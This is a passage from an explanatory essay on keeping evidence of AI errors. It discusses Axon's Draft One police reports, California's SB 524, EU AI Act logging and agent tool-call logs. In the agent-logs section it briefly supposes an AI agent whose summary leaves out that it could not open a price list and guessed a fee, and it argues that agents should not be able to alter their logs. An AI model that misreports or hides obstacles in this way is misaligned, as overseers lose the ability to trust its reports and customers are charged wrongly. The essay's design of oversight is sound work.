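Suppose a town council uses an AI to write a notice about flooding. The council must label the notice as AI-generated unless an official reviews it and the council takes editorial responsibility. If a reviewed notice then sent people down a flooded road, the public would see only the council's name. The exemption makes sense as a rule about responsibility, since readers know who must answer for the notice. But it leaves a large gap in the evidence about AI errors, because text that a person has signed off needs no label. The provision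 doesn't cover Maria's email at all, since she sent it to one customer and didn't publish it.

### Police reports without a saved draft

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a tool that writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer edits the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's own records system. Prosecutors use such reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges use them to decide whether to detain a suspect before trial.

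The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not save its drafts, so the AI's version was gone once the officer closed the window. If the final report contained a false statement, the only evidence of whether the AI or the officer had introduced it was the officer's memory.

EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but Axon doesn't dispute this finding. EFF quotes an Axon product manager telling a roundtable, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He explained the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices.

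Axon defends Draft One by pointing to its audit trail and saying that its safeguards make the use of the product "visible at every stage". The trail that EFF examined showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. This proves that an AI took part, but it can't show what the AI wrote.

Axon's other defence is past practice. One of its directors argued that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every version of a report. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike one written in a word processor. Axon also compares the tool to the phone lines that many officers already use to complete reports before signing them. This comparison is closer because in both cases the officer signs text they didn't type. But an officer on the phone decides what to report, whereas Draft One selects what to include from a recording.

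Some departments couldn't list which reports were written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". But Axon keeps its own records. When a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's request, Axon told it, "We track which reports use Draft One internally", and sent the data.

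Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a programme that makes the comparison Axon's customers couldn't. A language model compares AI drafts with the reports that officers submitted, to learn how accurate the drafts are. Agencies can opt out. The software removes names, dates and addresses and keeps a summary of the edits. Axon's example is "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon". Removing the details protects the people in the report, and the summary may help Axon improve the product, but such a summary couldn't show a court that the AI had named the wrong man.

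### California's SB 524

California now requires police to keep the draft. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has four main requirements for a report written partly or fully with AI:

- The report must name the AI program and state that AI was used.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
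- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

According to EFF, Utah passed a law that same year requiring a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy. California went further by requiring that the draft be kept, so an investigator there should be able to compare it with the final report.

An earlier version of the bill, available on LegiPlex, would have made agencies keep every draft. In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), the president of a police association said this would have burdened short-staffed forces and created "broad liability". The association lobbied for amendments and welcomed the narrower law. Fresno's police, who already used Draft One, told KVPR they didn't expect the new rules to be especially burdensome.

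The fear of liability is reasonable, because a defence lawyer could use the draft to show that an officer signed a false sentence the AI had made up, or added a damaging claim that wasn't in the AI's version. SB 524 reduces the risk by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement, which should make it harder to treat the AI's wording as something the officer said.

A saved draft can also help disprove false excuses. EFF describes an officer whose testimony contradicts their report and who tells the court, "the AI wrote that". Without the draft, that claim would be hard to disprove. The draft could show whether the AI wrote the disputed passage, so keeping drafts helps prevent people from being blamed for AI errors and AI from being blamed for human ones.

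The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft and lets administrators download it. It also describes a report that lists Draft One use across a department, which should help with requests like the one Lafayette turned down.

Draft retention is off by default because, Axon says, departments should first update their record-keeping policies. A department in a state that doesn't require drafts to be kept may never switch it on. Departments can choose to have a draft deleted along with the footage behind it, but if they keep reports longer than footage, the draft will be deleted while the report remains. This could break California's rule on keeping drafts, and Axon warns in its guide that departments in this position should not use the setting.

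### What a saved draft cannot show

Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these details. The audit trail records only that the officer supplied some.

Suppose the saved draft states that a man was holding a knife, but nobody mentions a knife in the recording. The AI may have invented it, or the officer may have typed "he had a knife" into the notes. The draft would look the same either way. SB 524 defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which doesn't separate the officer's facts from the AI's when the software has blended them.

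The edits can mislead as well. Departments can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft before they submit the report, and moving or deleting words counts. An officer who thinks the draft is fine must still change it, so comparing the draft with the report will show many edits that corrected nothing. A large number of edits therefore doesn't prove careful review.

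Departments can also have Draft One plant absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. This is a weak version of the planted-error test, because an officer who deletes them has probably at least skimmed the text but might still miss a plausible error, such as the wrong colour for a car.

Comparing two versions of a text doesn't always show how one became the other. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, points out that correcting a word can leave the same before and after texts as deleting it and writing a replacement from scratch. The problem is more serious in Maria's case. She might leave the assistant's $180 alone, or she might delete it, check the price list, read the wrong line and type $180 again. The draft and the sent email would match either way, but in the second case she would have made the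 same mistake independently. Only a history of her edits would distinguish the two cases.

Even a full edit history records only who entered the words, and that person may not be the source of the mistake. If Maria asks a chatbot on her phone for the fee and types its answer into the email, the history will show that she typed $180. Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that she may later believe she came up with the figure herself.

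No draft can show whether Maria would have got the fee right by herself. To find that out, the company still needs the comparison with unaided work.

### A minimal record for one email or note

These gaps suggest keeping the record below, which would be enough to fill in the three-field form for most mistakes in a single email or clinical note.

| Field | What to save | What it helps to establish |
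|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, any notes from the user, the source message or recording, and the documents the AI retrieved | Whether the AI introduced the mistake or repeated one |
| Model version | The model, the product version and the standing instructions | Whether an update caused the mistake or has since fixed it |
| Draft | Each version the AI produced, before anyone edited it | Where the mistake first appeared |
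| Final text | What the person sent or signed | Whether the mistake was passed on |
| Differences | Edits with their times, marked as typed, pasted or inserted by AI | What the person changed, removed or added |
| Review time | When the draft appeared and when the person signed off | Whether they had a realistic chance to read it |
| Approver | Who signed off, and whether they approved this item or a whole batch | Who released the text |
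| Later corrections | A link to any complaint, refund or amended note | Which old drafts turned out to be wrong |

Maria has to do hardly any extra work for this, because the software already has most of the information at some point and just has to save it. The exception is the link to later corrections, which requires someone in complaints to attach the complaint to the original email, and people will often forget.

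Storing text costs very little. If the record of one email takes 20 kilobytes, 100,000 emails need about two gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The audio of a 15-minute consultation, recorded at a modest quality for speech, takes roughly 3.6 megabytes, so 100,000 consultations need about 360 gigabytes. Protecting the files, answering requests for them and deciding when to delete them will probably cost more than the disks.

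Privacy is a harder problem, especially in medicine. A recording holds everything the patient said, including what the doctor rightly left out of the note, so leaking it would do more damage than leaking the notes alone. But without the recording, nobody can tell whether the AI scribe left something out or the patient never mentioned it.

A clinic could compromise by keeping each draft for as long as the note, deleting most recordings after a few weeks, and keeping a random sample for audit with the patients' consent. The audit would show whether the scribe often drops symptoms. But if a patient discovered an omission a year later, the recording would probably be gone. That loss of evidence may be acceptable because it avoids storing thousands of private conversations.

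### How an investigator would use it

Suppose Maria's company had kept these records. Her colleague in complaints opens the one for the disputed email and finds $180 in both the draft and the final text. Maria's only edit was the customer's name. The mistake therefore began in the draft, and Maria passed it on.

The colleague then looks at the inputs. The customer's message names the larger machine, so the prompt wasn't at fault. The list of retrieved documents shows only the price page for the smaller machine. That page is correct, which means the assistant's search picked the wrong page, and an engineer now knows to repair the search.

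Next, the engineer searches for other drafts in which the same version quoted the smaller machine's fee to customers who lease the larger one. Suppose there are 14, and staff corrected nine before sending them. The other five went to customers, only one of whom complained, so the complaint log would have held a single entry for staff error. The company can now write to the other four customers before their bills arrive. It can also make a first estimate of how often staff catch this mistake, nine times out of 14, although the sample is small.

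The same steps work for a clinical note if the input survives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the police bill, recounts a healthcare worker's testimony about an AI that described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a doctor signed that note unchanged, the draft and the final text would match, and someone investigating it later might assume the patient had admitted to using drugs. The recording would show what the patient had said.

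Review time is the field most likely to upset staff, and it's easy to misread. About ten seconds is enough to read a three-line email but not a 500-word clinical note, which takes about two minutes at an ordinary reading speed. A long review time is weak evidence that the doctor read the note, because they may have left it open while seeing another patient.

If managers use the times to rank their staff, people will learn to leave drafts open for longer, and the times will no longer be a useful measure. The company could let investigators see an individual's times only when investigating a particular error, and give managers team totals instead. Totals are often more useful because they can reveal a workload problem, such as everyone signing off in a few seconds on Monday mornings. Staff will still have to trust the company to keep to the rule, and a court might order it to hand over the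 individual times.

People who don't trust the logging may move to tools that keep no record. An employee who dislikes having their reviews timed can paste the customer's message into a chatbot on their own phone. That is worse for the customer's privacy and leaves the company with less evidence than before. The Melbourne survey's findings on hidden AI use make this a realistic worry.

Marking pasted text helps a little. Xiao notes that Grammarly Authorship, a commercial tool, distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports. A company's email program could mark a pasted paragraph as "source unknown", so that an investigator wouldn't assume Maria wrote it. The company should also track how much staff use the logged assistant. If recorded AI errors and use of the assistant both fall by half after logging begins, the errors may only have moved to AI tools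 the company doesn't log.

### Logs for agents

Monitoring an agent requires a different record, because there may be no draft to review. Suppose Maria's agent handles the same enquiry, and the company logs each *tool call*, an instruction from the agent to another piece of software.

| Time | Account | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Lease agent, for Maria | Search price documents for the early exit fee | Page for the smaller machine |
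| 14:02:13 | Lease agent, for Maria | Send reply quoting $180 | Sent |
| 15:40:31 | Lease agent, for Maria | Read the customer's answer | Customer agrees |
| 15:40:34 | Lease agent, for Maria | Close lease in the billing system | Lease closed, $480 charged |

The log shows that the mistake came from the search, that no person approved the reply, and that the billing system had the right fee. It can't show why the agent didn't detect that the two figures differed. The company also needs to keep the inputs and the model version, as it would for a draft.

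The account column distinguishes the agent's actions from Maria's. If the agent had used her login, an investigator would have to guess from the speed of the actions that no person had taken them.

The record should also include the agent's permissions at the time, who granted them, and which actions needed approval. A log published after the AWS outage, showing what the engineer's role allowed and what Kiro did with those permissions, would have let outsiders judge both Amazon's account and the newspaper's.

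The systems that receive the agent's instructions should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it. Maria's agent also reports "61 enquiries answered" at the end of the day, but that summary is itself AI output and can contain an AI-origin error. Even an accurate summary could omit that one of the answers gave the wrong fee.

The summary could also leave out an obstacle that affected the work. If Maria's agent couldn't open the price list and guessed the fee, the failed attempt would appear in the log even if the agent didn't mention it.

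A summary can still be useful if other software checks it. Xiao's writing tool, Reactant, makes an agent declare each change it made to a document, then checks that the declared changes turn the old text into the new one and rejects the declaration if they don't. Xiao notes that a match doesn't prove the new text is correct. Maria's company could similarly compare the "61 enquiries answered" with the number of replies in the mail server's log.

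The objections to saving drafts also apply to agent logs, sometimes more strongly. An agent that reads a whole mailbox will copy many customers' messages into its log, so the company may want to store references to the messages instead. Those references will work only as long as the messages are kept.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after its release and oversee its operation. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list what to record, so a provider might log that an AI scribe produced a note without keeping the draft. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must include the times of use, the database,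 the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 26(6) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The main example is data protection law, which may require earlier deletion. This duty doesn't cover logs held by the vendor, but the Act places a similar duty on the vendor.

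Neither duty applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The high-risk rules may cover an AI scribe if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

California requires police to keep the AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself, which helps when an error takes a long time to surface. Keeping logs for the six-month minimum is enough for a wrong fee, because the bill arrives within weeks. But if a specialist noticed after a year that a note had left out the patient's depression, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could already have deleted them.
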